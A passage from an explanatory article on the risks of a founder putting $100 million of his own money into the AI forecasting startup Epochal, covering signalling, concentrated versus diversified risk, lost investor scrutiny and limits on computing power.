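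Zhang's $100 million investment also gives other people good evidence that he believes in Epochal. In 1977 the economists Hayne Leland and David Pyle showed mathematically that a founder's own stake can be a credible signal of a project's quality, because holding a large stake costs more for someone who knows the project is bad. Whether Zhang is right about Epochal depends on how well models trained on past events forecast new ones, which nobody, including him, can know yet.

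### The risks of self-funding

Zhang's money, job and reputation now depend on the same company. Suppose a startup like Epochal has a 10% chance of returning 20 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. On average, investors double their money, but someone with a single investment has a 90% chance of losing all of it. A fund that divides the same sum equally among 30 such companies needs two successes to make a profit. If the companies succeed or fail independently, the chance of fewer than two successes is

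0.9³⁰ + 30 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁹ ≈ 18%.

The fund has the same average return and a much smaller chance of a loss. How serious the risk is for Zhang depends on his total wealth, which is also unknown. Losing $100 million would hurt someone with $1 billion but could ruin someone with $120 million.

His employees share some of this risk. If Zhang ran into financial trouble or lost interest, Epochal would have no other known investor to turn to. Candidates who are offered shares instead of a higher salary also have no outside price for judging the shares' value.

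Another drawback is the loss of outside scrutiny. Before investing $100 million, a venture capital firm would normally have lawyers check the company's contracts. The lawyers would almost certainly have asked where the archive's trillion pages came from and what rights Epochal has to sell access to them. The firm might also have asked for evidence that training on the archive improves forecasts before paying for more of it. Zhang can ask these questions too, but he has a strong interest in finding the answers satisfactory.

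A study published in 2017 gives this objection some support. Noam Wasserman, who studies company founders, analyzed 6,130 American startups and found that each additional level of founder control, over the board or the chief executive's job, was associated with a valuation 17% to 22% lower. This doesn't prove that control made the companies worse, since the most promising startups attract the most investors, who then ask for seats on the board. Outside investors had also set most of these valuations, so the results may not apply well to a company without outside investors.

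Outside money doesn't guarantee good judgment either. xAI had plenty of investors, and Musk still concluded that it had not been built right.

Limited computing power is the hardest risk for Epochal to avoid. River AI has 11 times as much money as Epochal, and the largest laboratories spend more than $100 million on computing every week. Epochal can compete with them if its archive lets its models learn more from each chip-hour, or if customers pay enough for Time Portal to fund its research. Otherwise it will need outside investors to build the model it has announced.

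The founders could keep more of the company by waiting to raise that money. If Epochal were worth $1 billion after a successful first model, they would give up 10% of it to raise $100 million, instead of 30%. If the first model disappoints, investors will probably offer less than they would have in November, when Epochal had a new product and no forecasting results to judge it by.
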